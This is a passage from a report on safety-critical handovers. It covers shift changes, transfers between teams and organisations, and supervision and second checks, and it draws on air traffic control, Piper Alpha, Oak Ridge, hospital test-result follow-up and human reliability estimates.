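Hospitals have found it hard to keep staff using the method. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study by Clarke and colleagues in which a structured electronic form raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. Much of the evidence comes from residents, so researchers know less about experienced doctors, according to *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*. Hospitals with far fewer resources have also adopted the method. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, an audit at a Sudanese teaching hospital, found improvement in every item of handover content but did not measure patient outcomes.

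These studies suggest that a structured handover with training is worthwhile. Only printing the five items on a card would probably help less.

### Relief in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers hand over their positions while traffic is moving, and some actions are due within minutes. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014) divides the handover into four stages. First, the relieving controller reads the status displays, watches the traffic and listens to the radio. The outgoing controller then explains anything the displays don't show and answers questions. Next, the relieving controller states that he or she has taken the position, and the outgoing controller notes the time. Finally, the outgoing controller stays to check for omissions and see whether the new controller needs help.

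Both controllers are equally responsible for a complete briefing. The outgoing controller must give it, and the relieving controller must insist on it and resolve any questions before taking over. The FAA adopted this procedure because controllers briefed one another in different ways and often forgot things, especially when they relied on memory.

FAA's *Chapter 2. Administration of Facilities* now requires managers to tailor the handover checklist to each position, review it every year and record the spoken briefing wherever practicable. A recent amendment, listed in FAA's *Explanation of Changes*, directs controllers to keep the checklist on display throughout the briefing.

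The evidence only partly supports the belief that the minutes after a relief are risky. *En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough, 2008) covers 1,965 cases between 2001 and 2004 in which controllers let aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Investigators listed the relief briefing as a cause in 455 of them. Of these, 95 happened in the controller's first ten minutes after taking over, more than in any later ten-minute period.

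This doesn't prove that the first ten minutes are more dangerous. Every controller who takes over works the first ten minutes, but many leave before the seventieth. Suppose 100 controllers take over and only 40 are still there an hour later. Even if the risk never changed, the first ten minutes would produce about two and a half times as many errors as minutes 61 to 70. In the FAA data the ratio was a little over three, at 95 errors against 29. Without knowing how long controllers usually stayed, nobody can tell whether the handover itself added errors. Controllers may also take over just as traffic is getting busy.

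Investigators detailed what had gone wrong with the briefing in only 37 of the 455 cases, and just over half of those fell in the first ten minutes. In that period, the new controller had more often failed to use information from the briefing than failed to receive it, by about nine instances to five when calculated from the percentages. These numbers are too small to settle the matter, but they suggest that a handover can go wrong even when the briefing includes the necessary information.

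Bailey and colleagues suggest that an incoming controller who has worked the same airspace many times may rely on a general feel for the traffic and never grasp the outgoing controller's plan. If that plan requires an aircraft to turn within the next ten minutes, the incoming controller can hear about the turn and still miss why it matters or when it is due. They conclude that a complete briefing is necessary but doesn't ensure that the incoming controller is mentally ready.

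For other shift work, a sensible precaution is for the outgoing owner to keep any action due in the first half-hour until it is done. If that person can't stay, the new owner should do it first, and the deputy should check it early.

### Piper Alpha, 1988

The Piper Alpha oil and gas platform in the North Sea had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. It normally ran one and kept the other on standby. On 6 July 1988 the standby, pump A, was out of service for maintenance. Workers had also removed its relief valve, which protected the pump from excessive pressure, for testing. The Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Process Safety* records that they had not finished when the day shift ended at 18:00. They left a blind flange, a metal plate that closes the end of a pipe, where the valve had been.

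The outgoing and incoming crews discussed the work on the pump but not the missing valve. CCPS's *Remembering Piper Alpha* (2013), a safety bulletin for chemical plants, adds that the valve was not mentioned in the control room log or the maintenance log. The two jobs had separate work permits, so an operator who read the pump's permit would not have learned about the valve from it.

At about 21:45 pump B stopped, and the operators could not restart it. They knew pump A was out of service, but Engineers Ireland's *Piper Alpha what have we learned* explains that it was reasonable to consider starting it, because its maintenance had not begun and its fault was not especially serious. The plate was not readily visible from the pump, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Piper Alpha case history*. When the operators started pump A, the plate leaked and the condensate exploded.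 The disaster killed 167 men.

The public inquiry considered this sequence the most likely explanation. Little physical evidence remained and none of the platform's senior managers survived, so the inquiry relied on other witnesses and on experts. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* reports that the inquiry concluded the leak may have been only 30 kg over 30 seconds. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, found that the operators didn't know the valve was missing because of failings in both the shift handover and the permit system.

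The item forgotten at handover explains why experienced operators started a pump they should have left alone, but it does not by itself explain the 167 deaths. CCPS also lists failures of design, training and emergency response among the root causes.

Refitting the valve was a safety action with a deadline, although nobody seems to have treated it as one. It had to be done before the next start of pump A, which could come at any moment once pump B failed. The partial handover was probably worse than saying nothing, because the night crew had a harmless explanation for pump A being out of service and no reason to look for another. A short entry would have been enough: "Pump A has no relief valve. Do not start it until the valve is back and tested." A tag with the same words on the pump's start control would have warned the operators even if the handover conversation had failed.

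Some workers already knew that handovers and log entries were often inadequate. In September 1987 an accident on the platform killed a contract rigger. Lloyd's Market Association's *Piper Alpha* (2020) notes that the accident exposed weaknesses in both the permits and the shift handover, but the operator did not correct them.

### A sample entry with nine hours left

Suppose a nuclear plant's emergency generator B failed a test at 04:00 on Monday because of a fault in the governor, which controls the engine's speed. The technical specifications allow 72 hours for the repair, so the deadline is 04:00 on Thursday. The night shift takes over at 19:00 on Wednesday, with nine hours left. The names and working times are invented.

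| Field | Entry at Wednesday's handover |
|---|---|
| Action | Repair generator B and return it to service |
| Clock | Started Monday 04:00. Ends Thursday 04:00 |
| Time left at 19:00 | 9 hours |
| Done so far | Mechanics removed the old governor. The new one arrived at 17:20 and is beside the engine |
| Still to do | Fit the governor (3 hours), run the test (2 hours), review the results (30 minutes) |
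| Spare time | 3 hours 30 minutes |
| Internal deadline | Thursday 02:00 |
| Outgoing owner | Doyle, day maintenance supervisor. On the phone until 22:00 |
| New owner | Marsh, night maintenance supervisor. Accepted 18:52, effective 19:00 |
| Deputy | Okafor, night shift manager. Accepted 18:55, effective 19:00 |
| Deputy's check | At 23:30, ask Marsh whether the governor is in place |
| If it is late | If the governor is not in place at 23:30, Okafor calls the plant manager |
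| If the deadline passes | Operators begin shutting down the reactor at 04:00 |
| Proof of completion | Test results within limits, and a senior operator's log entry declaring the generator operable |

The check is at 23:30 because the test and review take two and a half hours once the governor is fitted. If the governor is fitted by then, the crew can finish at 02:00, with two hours left for a second attempt if something goes wrong. If the check were at 02:00, Okafor would learn of a late repair when there was no longer time for even one test before the deadline.

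Doyle and Marsh should go through the entry beside the generator, where Marsh can check that the new governor is there and is the right type. Marsh might then say, "I own generator B from 19:00. It has to be back in service by 04:00, and I'm aiming for 02:00. The governor goes in first, then the test. If it isn't in by 23:30, Okafor calls the plant manager." Doyle confirms or corrects this and stays responsible until 19:00. If Marsh is called to another emergency at 18:58, Doyle keeps the action and tells Okafor.

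### Signs of a failed handover

A supervisor can look for these signs soon after the shift change, while the outgoing crew is still easy to reach:

- The outgoing and incoming owners give different answers when someone asks who has the action.
- The new owner can describe the fault but doesn't know how much time is left.
- A patrol or watch has stopped, and nobody can point to the entry that ended it.
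- Equipment is out of service or a switch is in an unusual position, and the explanation on the log doesn't account for all of it.
- The register still shows the name of somebody who has gone home.
- One person accepted a dozen actions in the same minute.
- The relief asked no questions about a complicated job.
- The new crew is repeating work, or waiting for a part that has already arrived.

Some of these have innocent explanations. For example, an operator who handed over the same pump yesterday may have nothing to ask. If the supervisor can't find out who owns an action, he or she should become its owner, put the equipment in a safe state if necessary, and call the outgoing owner at home.

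## Handing the action to another team or organisation

At a shift change, the outgoing and incoming owners usually do the same job, at the same station, for the same supervisor. When an action goes to another team, the two owners may share none of these. Suppose someone in the control room asks the maintenance planner to have a fire door repaired by 18:00. The two may never meet, and the planner may reasonably consider other jobs more urgent. If they disagree, the lowest-ranking manager with authority over both may be the plant manager. If an outside company is responsible for the repair, there may be no such manager.

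Often the handover also has no fixed time. An outgoing operator knows when the relief operator is late, because he or she is still waiting to go home. But someone who e-mails an action to another team and gets no reply can't tell whether that team has started work or never read the message.

### Oak Ridge, 2019

On 13 November 2019, staff at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, drained a sprinkler system in a building that holds highly enriched uranium, so that they could inspect the inside of the pipes. Duncan and Weathers (2019), in *Oak Ridge Activity Report for Week Ending November 15, 2019*, describe what happened next. The building's safety rules gave staff two ways to make up for the missing sprinklers:

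- Patrol the area within two hours, and every four hours after that.
- Remove unattended powered trucks, such as forklifts, from the area and make sure that the fire doors are closed.

Staff began with patrols and did the first two on time. When the inspections had to continue the next day, staff decided to switch to the other option so that nobody would have to patrol overnight. They moved the trucks, but the doors stayed open because of a miscommunication about who was closing them. The shift technical advisor discovered this the next morning when arriving for the day's first patrol. Because the doors were open, patrols had still been required overnight, and staff had missed four. Patrols were due every four hours, so nobody had patrolled the area for at least 16 hours.

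The plan was for nobody to patrol, so this was not a case of a patrol team failing to turn up. Duncan and Weathers, the safety board's inspectors at the site, do not identify the people or groups involved or explain how anyone passed on the request to close the doors. The misunderstanding may have been between two departments or two people on the same crew. Either way, the patrols stopped before anyone had confirmed that both parts of the alternative were in place. If one person had owned the whole switch to the alternative, and patrols had continued until that person saw the doors shut, the misunderstanding would probably have led to just one extra patrol.

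An earlier lapse at Y-12 shows that a clear owner is not enough if the request is vague. Meszaros and Rauch (2017) report in *Oak Ridge Activity Report for Week Ending November 17, 2017* that a shift manager used a map to brief an operator on a fire patrol, but the operator left out two locked rooms. The manager and operator had different understandings of which areas the patrol covered. The inspectors suggested that a checklist of the exact route might help. People on the same crew often know which rooms a patrol covers, but another team may have only the request to go by.

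### Test results that arrive after the patient leaves

Hospitals have the best figures on actions that pass between organisations. Patients often go home before the laboratory has finished all their tests. By the time a result arrives, the hospital doctor has new patients, and the patient's own doctor may not know about the test. If the result is abnormal, one of them has to act on it.

In *Patient safety concerns arising from test results that return after hospital discharge* (2005), Christopher Roy and colleagues followed 2,644 patients discharged from two teaching hospitals. For 41% of them, a total of 2,033 test results came back after they had left. Reviewers judged that 191 of these results (9.4%) might require action. The researchers surveyed hospital and primary care doctors about 155 of the 191 and received answers about 105. The doctors had not known about 65 of the 105 (62%). They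 agreed that 24 of those 65 called for action and that 8 were urgent. The researchers could not determine whether any patient came to harm as a result.

Krishnasamy, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge*, describe a more recent case that did end in harm. A child reported pain on urinating the night before going home. The night doctor ordered a urine culture, but the team that discharged the child didn't know about it. The culture grew bacteria, and nobody followed up the result. Several days later the child came back with an infection that had spread from the urinary tract. The child needed intensive care but recovered fully.

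In the researchers' survey of 25 hospital paediatricians and 25 trainees at the same hospital, only three paediatricians and two trainees said it was always or often clear who should follow up such results. The survey was small and covered only one hospital, but others report the same confusion. *Improving the Timeliness of Test Result Management After Discharge*, which describes a project at another children's service, lists uncertainty about the responsible doctor among the causes of missed results. That service had no standard process, and its doctors dealt with 53% of late results within 36 hours.

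#### Assigning results by rule and by e-mail

At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge of the patient at discharge, was responsible for any test results that arrived afterwards. Dalal, Schnipper and colleagues added an automatic notice, described in *Implementation and Evaluation of an Automated Email Notification System* (2012). When a clerk recorded that a patient had left, the software listed the unfinished tests. It checked the list just after midnight each day and e-mailed new results to the attending physician. The patient's primary care doctor received a copy if that doctor belonged to the hospital's network.

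The designers decided against sending the notice to whoever ordered the test because that person was typically a trainee or other junior clinician, and patients passed between several such clinicians during a stay.

The researchers randomly assigned doctors to receive the e-mails or not and asked them about 441 patients. A second trial at the hospital, from June 2011 to May 2012, checked patients' records to see whether anyone had followed up on the results that required action. Patient Safety Solutions' *More on Tests Pending at Discharge* (2018) summarises that trial.

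| Outcome | No e-mail | E-mail |
|---|---|---|
| Attending physician knew of a late result | 38% | 76% |
| Primary care doctor knew of a late result | 33% | 57% |
| Somebody recorded acting on a result that required it | 56.3% | 60.7% (not significant) |
| The same, for patients whose own doctor was in the network | 50% | 70% |

The same policy made the attending physicians who received no e-mails responsible for late results, but it did not alert them when there was something to do, and most were unaware of the results. The e-mails roughly doubled awareness. However, these figures rely on doctors' own answers, and 38% of the surveys sent to attending physicians and 57% of those sent to primary care doctors went unanswered.

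The e-mails had much less effect on action. In the second trial, about 40% of the results that required action had no recorded follow-up, with or without an e-mail, and six of them were tissue samples that showed cancer. Some doctors may have acted without writing it down. The median time to recorded action was 9 days with an e-mail and 14 days without one.

The notices also depended on an accurate list of names. If somebody typed a primary care doctor's name instead of choosing it from the database, the software might not recognise it and would send that doctor nothing. The system was weakest when the action had to pass to someone outside the organisation. Doctors outside the network had no secure address, so the software gave their phone numbers to the attending physician instead. Dalal and colleagues suspected that the attending physicians did not call, although very few outside doctors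 answered the survey.

CRICO's *Researchers Design System to Alert Physicians of Tests Pending at Discharge* reports that many doctors were unhappy when the hospital later switched the system off during a change of record software, because they had come to rely on it. CRICO, a malpractice insurer, funded the second trial. Doctors who rely on a notice have less reason to keep their own list, so a hospital that withdraws the notice needs to warn people and replace it.

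#### Sending the result to two doctors

Notifying two doctors in case one misses the message may make timely follow-up less likely. Hardeep Singh and colleagues (2009) followed 1,196 electronic alerts about seriously abnormal scans at a veterans' hospital in Houston and its clinics. Doctors had not opened 18% of the alerts within two weeks. When an alert went to two people, the odds that it stayed unopened were about twice as high, and so were the odds that nobody took timely action. Singh told Diagnostic Imaging that each recipient may believe the follow-up belongs to someone else, which is diffusion of responsibility again. The hospital didn't choose at random which alerts went to two people, so those cases may also have been harder to follow up for other reasons.

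Opening the alert made little difference. 7.3% of opened alerts and 9.7% of unopened ones received no timely action, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to AuntMinnie's *Some critical alerts for imaging tests are ignored, study shows*, an alert dropped off the doctor's list once opened. A doctor who read one and then took a phone call had no reminder left on the list.

When the radiologist also spoke to the doctor, the odds of an alert going without timely action were about 88% lower. Radiologists may have called mainly about the most alarming scans, which doctors would have acted on anyway. But unlike an opened message, a conversation also lets the doctor say "I'll deal with it" and lets the caller ask again if the answer is unclear.

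### Transfer of command

Fire, police and medical services regularly work on the same emergency, and the person in charge often changes during the response. In the United States they use the Incident Command System, a standard way of organising an emergency response, normally under one incident commander. The commander is a common supervisor for people from different agencies, whereas two separate teams have no such supervisor.

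The Federal Emergency Management Agency's training material *Transfer of Command Procedures* asks the outgoing and incoming commanders to meet face to face whenever possible. The outgoing commander gives a complete briefing, and everyone at the incident learns the date and time of the change. The outgoing commander may then take another job at the incident, which keeps someone with first-hand knowledge on the scene.

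FEMA also teaches that command does not necessarily change when a more qualified person arrives. The newcomer may take over under the agency's rules, leave the current commander in charge and monitor the work, or ask for someone more experienced. Without this rule, a junior fire officer could stop giving orders when a chief arrives, while the chief assumes the junior officer is still in charge. The same confusion can occur in an office when a manager joins an email thread about an overdue task.

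Fire Engineering's *Transfer of Command* warns that crews often can't carry out some or all of the recommended transfer steps in an emergency. If time is short, they should skip other steps before skipping the spoken acceptance.

Software companies face a similar problem when a service fails and engineers in several countries work on it. Google based its method on the Incident Command System. Its *Managing Incidents* describes how command passes between offices by phone or video call. After a full briefing, the outgoing commander says, "You're now the incident commander, okay?" and stays on the call until the other person firmly acknowledges it. Everyone else working on the incident then hears who is in charge.

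In an invented example in the chapter, a service starts to fail at 14:00. At 17:00 the commander begins looking for replacements and updates a shared document on the state of the incident. At 17:45 the team holds a short conference call, and at 18:00 its members hand over to colleagues in another office. The commander sets a time for the handover because an outage has no natural shift change, and allows an hour to prepare.

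Google's commander also holds every role they have not delegated. If nobody has taken on the job of informing customers, for example, it belongs to the commander. This keeps two teams from each waiting for the other to act, though an action can still go wrong in other ways.

Google reports that planning and practising its method shortened the average time to recover from failures, but it gives no figures and does not separate the effect of the handover from that of the rest of the method. The case for its spoken handover depends more on failures that occur without one, such as the lapse at Hope Creek.

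### Who owns an action in transit

Somebody has to own the action between the request and the reply. An organisation can leave it with the sender until the receiver accepts, give it to the receiver as soon as the request goes out, or have a coordinator hold it throughout. No trial appears to have compared these rules, so the comparison below relies on cases and on reasoning about how each rule would work.

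| Rule | Suits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sender keeps it until acceptance | Actions that the sender can do or pursue if no reply comes | The sender goes off duty, or has no authority over the receiver |
| Receiver owns it on dispatch | Desks with staff at all hours and a duty to act on every request | Nobody reads the message, it goes to the wrong person, or two recipients wait for each other |
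| Coordinator holds it throughout | Many similar actions between the same teams | The coordinator can't do the work, is away, or has too many actions to chase |

Keeping the action with the sender works badly if the sender is about to leave. Patient Safety Solutions notes that some hospital doctors work schedules that keep them away for long periods, and some never return to the same hospital. The Wisconsin Hospital Association's *Communication Orders After Discharge* describes a project that for this reason decided against having discharging doctors follow up tests. The remedy is to assign the action to the sender's post. If the discharging doctor is away, the action then belongs to whoever is on call for the same department, provided somebody has handed it over.

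Transferring ownership when an action is sent is convenient for the sender, who can clear it from a list by pressing a button, but the Houston alerts show the danger. Transferring on sending is safer when the receiver answers immediately, as a fire service does when somebody phones about a fire. In that case the caller hears the acceptance, so it makes no practical difference whether ownership transfers on sending or on acceptance.

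Coordinators can chase replies that busy specialists would forget to chase. In *Interprofessional Initiative to Address Tests Pending at Discharge for Hospitalized Pediatric Patients*, Vepraskas, Chou and colleagues (2024) had case managers pass on abnormal results. For the most urgent results, which were bacteria growing in a child's blood or spinal fluid, the case manager paged the doctor on call, who was certain to be on duty. For other abnormal results, the case manager e-mailed the doctor who had discharged the child and so knew the patient. That doctor was supposed to reply that he or she would deal with the result.

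A case manager can't decide on treatment, however, so a doctor still has to accept the action. Vepraskas and colleagues later suggested that case managers might be more useful if they focused on complicated tests and on contact with families and primary care doctors. For emergency departments, Patient Safety Solutions recommends a coordinator with medical authority, either the medical director or a delegate, who checks the previous day's tests for any that the original doctor has not acknowledged. Either kind of coordinator needs a deputy, because one person's absence could stall every action.

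### A default, with escalation

For most actions, the sender should keep ownership until a named person in the other team accepts it. The sender is the one person certain to know that the action exists. The procedure would be:

1. The sender contacts one person or one staffed post, and speaks to them if the deadline is near. The request includes the scope of the action, the deadline, the proof of completion and a time by which the sender needs an answer.
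2. The receiver says "I own it", refuses, or offers to do part of it. If the receiver takes only part, the sender keeps the rest.
3. The sender enters the new owner and the time of acceptance in the register and tells everyone who needs to know.
4. If no acceptance comes by the set time, the sender escalates to a manager with authority over both teams. Organisations with no common manager should agree on a contact in each before they need one.
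5. The sender starts the fallback, meaning whatever will keep people safe if the other team never replies.

The request should set the answer time early enough for the fallback to work:

latest time for acceptance = deadline − time to escalate − time to carry out the fallback

Suppose the next patrol at Oak Ridge had been due by 18:00, a call to the shift manager took 10 minutes, and a patrol took 30. If nobody had confirmed by 17:20 that the doors were shut, the owner should have called the shift manager then, and somebody should have started the patrol by 17:30. If the receiver's own work takes longer than the fallback, the sender needs the answer even earlier.

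In a second example, involving two organisations, a child leaves hospital at noon on Friday with a urine culture unfinished. The result should arrive at about 10:00 on Saturday, and if it shows an infection, the child needs a prescription by 14:00. The child's own doctor works at a practice that is closed from 17:00 on Friday until Monday. The names and times are invented.

| Time | What happens |
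|---|---|
| Friday 12:00 | Patel, the discharging doctor, phones the practice, sends the details and asks for an answer by 15:00 |
| Friday 15:00 | No answer. Patel calls the practice manager, who says nobody will be there on Saturday |
| Friday 16:00 | Patel hands the culture to Lindqvist, Saturday's on-call paediatrician, who says, "I own it from 08:00 tomorrow" |
| Saturday 08:00 | Lindqvist starts work and becomes the owner. Until then it belongs to Patel |
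| Saturday 11:00 | The ward's senior nurse, as deputy, asks Lindqvist whether the result is back |
| Saturday 11:20 | Lindqvist reads the result, phones the parents, sends a prescription and records all three |
| Monday 09:00 | The practice agrees to see the child that week, and Lindqvist enters the name of the doctor who accepted |

If ownership of the culture had passed to the practice when Patel sent the details, nobody would have been there to read the result all weekend. Leaving it with Patel would have sent the result to a doctor who was off duty.

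A hospital can't phone about every late test result, and more than nine in ten of those in the 2005 study called for no action. An e-mail that asks for a reply is enough for most. Phone calls are for results that could require treatment within hours or days, and for patients whose next doctor can't see the hospital's records.

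## Supervision, second checks and measuring whether it works

Even if a register names an owner, a deputy and a fallback for every action, those people can still forget the action, misunderstand it or sign for work they never did. Supervisors have to find these failures while there is still time to correct them.

The Department of Energy (1999) wants trainee shift supervisors to learn to recognise and correct weaknesses in how a crew communicates, checks its own work and uses procedures, and to reinforce good habits. Trainees also talk with the operations manager and experienced supervisors about real or imagined pressure to finish quickly.

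The supervisor can sit in on some briefings and handovers without running them and, for each action with a deadline, listen for the owner's name, the deadline and an explicit acceptance. *Guidance for Structured Behavioral Observations*, a draft for US nuclear inspectors, lists other things to watch for, such as whether a junior person raised a concern and whether the senior person responded without becoming defensive.

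Later in the shift, the supervisor finds the owner at work and asks when the action is due, what the next step is and what would make the owner call for help. An owner who knows the job can answer in half a minute. If the owner says "some time tonight" about a repair due at 04:00, the supervisor immediately gives the right time and has the owner repeat it. The supervisor should also ask where the mistake came from, because an unclear briefing will have misled other people too.

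### Escalation points

An owner who is struggling to complete an action has reasons to put off escalating it. A missing part may arrive within the hour, and asking for help can feel like admitting failure. With fixed escalation points, the owner doesn't have to decide when to escalate. The supervisor asks a set question after a set fraction of the allotted time has passed, and if the answer is unsatisfactory, the action goes up a level.

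| Clock used | Question | If the answer is no | One-hour limit | 72-hour repair | 60-day report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Does the owner have the people, parts and plan to finish? | The supervisor gets what is missing | 30 minutes | 36 hours | Day 30 |
| Three quarters | Will the remaining work fit in the remaining time, with some to spare? | A manager with authority over all the teams steps in | 45 minutes | 54 hours | Day 45 |
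| Nine tenths | Is the action finished? | Staff prepare the fallback | 54 minutes | About 65 hours | Day 54 |

These fractions are illustrative, though Y-12 similarly limits the time for assessing doubtful equipment to half the completion time. In the invented generator repair, the clock started at 04:00 on Monday, so the three-quarter point was 10:00 on Wednesday. The new governor arrived at 17:20 that day, so a plant manager who heard about the missing part at 10:00 would have had seven more hours to chase it.

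Escalating at a fixed fraction of the allowed time may leave too little of it for the fallback. Davis-Besse had six hours to reach hot shutdown, so escalating after nine tenths of that time would have left 36 minutes. If the shutdown takes three hours, the crew has to begin by the halfway point. The supervisor should escalate at the chosen fraction or at the last moment when the fallback would still work, whichever comes first.

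### Trials of supervisors' conversations

Zohar (2002), in *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, tested whether crews work more safely when their supervisors talk about safety more often. Line supervisors received weekly figures on how many of their conversations with workers had touched on safety. Interviewers collected the figures by asking workers about their most recent conversation with the supervisor. The supervisors' managers saw the same figures and used them to stress that safety was a high priority.

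*The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003) describes giving supervisors figures on the share of their conversations that touched on safety. That share rose from 9% to an average of 58%. Minor injuries fell significantly in the 18 crews whose supervisors received the figures and did not change in 18 comparison crews. Earplug use also improved, as did the safety climate, meaning the workers' shared view of how much safety counts when it competes with speed.

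Zohar and Luria then tried the method in three more companies, with 556 workers and 49 supervisors. Workers filled in a short form about the previous two hours, including a one-sentence quotation from any conversation with the supervisor. The researchers discarded the 8% of forms in which the quotation did not fit the other answers. Supervisors received their results every two weeks for three months, and the researchers continued observing for another four months.

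| Workplace | Conversations that touched on safety | Unsafe behaviour observed |
|---|---|---|
| Oil refinery, refining | 35% to 70% | About 20% to near zero |
| Oil refinery, canning and distribution | 25% to 65% | About 30% to near zero |
| Pasta and baked goods | 54% to 68% | 16% to near zero |
| Dairy | 15% to nearly 50% | Fell to about 30% |

Safety conversations kept increasing at the refinery and the dairy after the feedback stopped. Zohar and Luria think this happened because senior managers, who also saw the results, had started to treat safety as part of the supervisor's job.

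These three studies had no comparison groups. The researchers report strong correlations between supervisors' conversations and workers' behaviour, but any two measures that rise or fall steadily over the same months will correlate, whatever the cause. A multinational known for its emphasis on safety had also just taken control of the food plant.

Dairy workers with carts or forklifts were supposed to stop, open each door, go through, then stop again and close it. Many jammed the doors open instead, and they were still doing so about 40% of the time at the end, more than for any other unsafe habit observed there. The supervisors' attention made the least difference where the safe action was the most trouble. This is the most useful detail for anyone running a fire patrol, because walking around a building every hour at night is also a lot of trouble.

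#### A randomised trial

Zohar and Polachek (2014) tested the method more strictly in a later trial, *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, with 26 teams at a company that builds sections of large metal structures. They randomly assigned 13 supervisors to receive feedback and 13 to receive none, although one supervisor who was about to retire refused and swapped groups with another.

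Students phoned seven to nine workers in each team and asked how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to their supervisor when they last spoke. The supervisors in the feedback group saw their own averages in two private sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, six weeks apart, and set themselves a target for each. The two graduate students who led the sessions had about an hour's training and did not advise the supervisors on what to say.

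| Measure | Teams with feedback | Other teams |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of safety in the last conversation (1 to 3) | 1.84 to 2.78 | 1.68 to 1.89 |
| Importance of speed in the last conversation (1 to 3) | 2.27 to 1.41 | 2.38 to 2.32 |
| Workers' own rating of how safely they worked (1 to 5) | 2.81 to 3.20 | 2.75 to 2.93 |
| Safety audit (1 to 10) | 6.01 to 7.79 | 6.23 to 6.09 |

The audit is the best evidence, because the two outside consultants who did it did not know which teams had received feedback. The workers' answers are weaker evidence, because ratings of safe behaviour also rose in the comparison teams, perhaps because the phone calls had made workers think about safety. The published averages for teamwork messages also include values of about 0.8 on a scale that starts at 1, so at least that part of the table must contain a mistake. The company changed owners before a follow-up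 planned for a year later, and nobody measured whether the gains lasted.

A supervisor who asks only about deadlines could encourage speed over safety. The researchers counted talk of timetables as a message about speed, and supervisors who received feedback gave fewer of these messages by the second session. A mechanic may hear "Will it be finished by four?" as an order to hurry. Asking about the next step and the test that will prove the repair works makes it clearer that the supervisor doesn't want corners cut.

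#### Weaker results elsewhere

Classroom training alone has done less. Schwatka, Goldenhar and colleagues (2019), in *A training intervention to improve frontline construction leaders' safety leadership practices*, randomly assigned 20 American building contractors to take a two-and-a-half-hour course early or late. Two and four weeks later, supervisors in the early group said they understood and used the skills better. Their crews reported no significant change in the supervisors, in their own behaviour or in the safety climate. Supervisors may have judged themselves generously, or four weeks may have been too short for crews to notice a change.

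Who receives the coaching also seems to matter. Building sites became safer when Danish foremen received coaching and regular feedback. But when researchers instead coached the safety coordinators at three of six Danish sites, neither safety conversations nor site conditions improved measurably. The coordinators may have seen managing cost and schedule as their real job.

Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022), in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, reviewed 100 studies published up to 2015. They found modest short-term effects from improving leaders' communication about safety, and larger effects from engineering changes that work whether or not anyone chooses to use them. For deadlines, the equivalent is a system that prevents power from rising past 40% until the trip channels are enabled. Plants that can build such a system should do so before relying on reminders.

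These trials support giving supervisors regular feedback based on what their workers heard. They provide weaker evidence that a single course helps much. None of the trials counted missed deadlines.

### How much a second check helps

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people will make a given error, so that engineers can include human error in calculations of accident risk. The best-known source of these estimates is Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, completed in 1983 at Sandia National Laboratories for the NRC.

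Three of its estimates are enough for a simple calculation. A person following a written procedure of more than ten steps has a 1 in 100 chance of leaving out any particular step. If the person ticks off each step correctly, the chance falls to 3 in 1,000. Someone who checks routine work against a written document overlooks an error about 1 time in 10. If the check is truly independent, the chance that both people miss the step is the product of the two:

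0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 10 in every 10,000 actions

Most checkers are not independent. A colleague who knows the owner is careful will expect to find the work done. The handbook calls this dependence, meaning that one person's failure makes the other's more likely. It gives a formula for each of five levels of dependence, where *N* is the chance that an independent checker would miss the error, here 0.1.

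| Dependence | Chance that the checker misses it too | With *N* = 0.1 | Missed per 10,000, no check-off | Missed per 10,000, with check-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second check | | | 100 | 30 |
| Zero | *N* | 0.10 | 10 | 3 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 0.145 | 14.5 | 4.4 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 0.229 | 22.9 | 6.9 |
| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 0.55 | 55 | 16.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 100 | 30 |

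An independent check catches nine omissions in ten, but a highly dependent one catches fewer than half. Giving the owner a check-off list and no checker works better than a highly dependent check (30 misses against 55). Training the checker can't solve this, because even a checker who never missed anything when working independently (*N* = 0) would still miss half the errors at high dependence.

In the LaSalle purge, a deputy who asks the control room engineer "Did you stop it?" relies heavily on that engineer's memory. Looking at the valve lights before speaking to anybody takes no longer and is much closer to an independent check.

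#### Four handovers

An action that passes through five shifts has four handovers, and the outgoing owner could leave it out at any of them. If *p* is the chance of losing the action at one handover, the chance of losing it somewhere along the way is:

1 − (1 − *p*)⁴

The table treats passing on the action as one step in a written handover procedure.

| Practice at each handover | Lost per 10,000, one handover | Lost per 10,000, four handovers |
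|---|---|---|
| No check-off, no second check | 100 | 394 |
| No check-off, checker who trusts the owner | 55 | 218 |
| Check-off, no second check | 30 | 119 |
| Check-off, checker who trusts the owner | 16.5 | 66 |
| No check-off, independent checker | 10 | 40 |
| Check-off, independent checker | 3 | 12 |

About 1 action in 25 is lost before the fifth owner starts work if neither precaution is used, compared with about 1 in 800 if both are. These figures don't include the chance that the fifth owner then fails to do the action.

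The calculation assumes that every handover carries the same risk, that a lapse at one handover doesn't affect the next, and that nobody ever finds a lost action. The last assumption is too pessimistic, because a relief operator may notice a switch in the wrong position, as one did at LaSalle in June 1984. The calculation also leaves out wrong deadlines, missing parts and other causes of lateness besides forgetting, so it understates the total number of missed deadlines.

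#### Criticism of the numbers

Swain and Guttmann published wide ranges because they had few direct measurements from nuclear plants and relied heavily on their own judgement, extrapolating from other kinds of work. The true rate of skipped steps could be three times higher or lower than their estimate, and the checker's failure rate five times higher or lower. If both estimates were wrong in the same direction, an owner with a check-off list and an independent checker could miss anywhere from 0.2 to 45 actions in 10,000, compared with the estimated 3.

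The dependence formulas are conventions for a few chosen points between no dependence and complete dependence, and the analyst has to decide which one fits. The checker's rate of 1 in 10 may already include some ordinary trust between colleagues, in which case the formulas count that trust twice.

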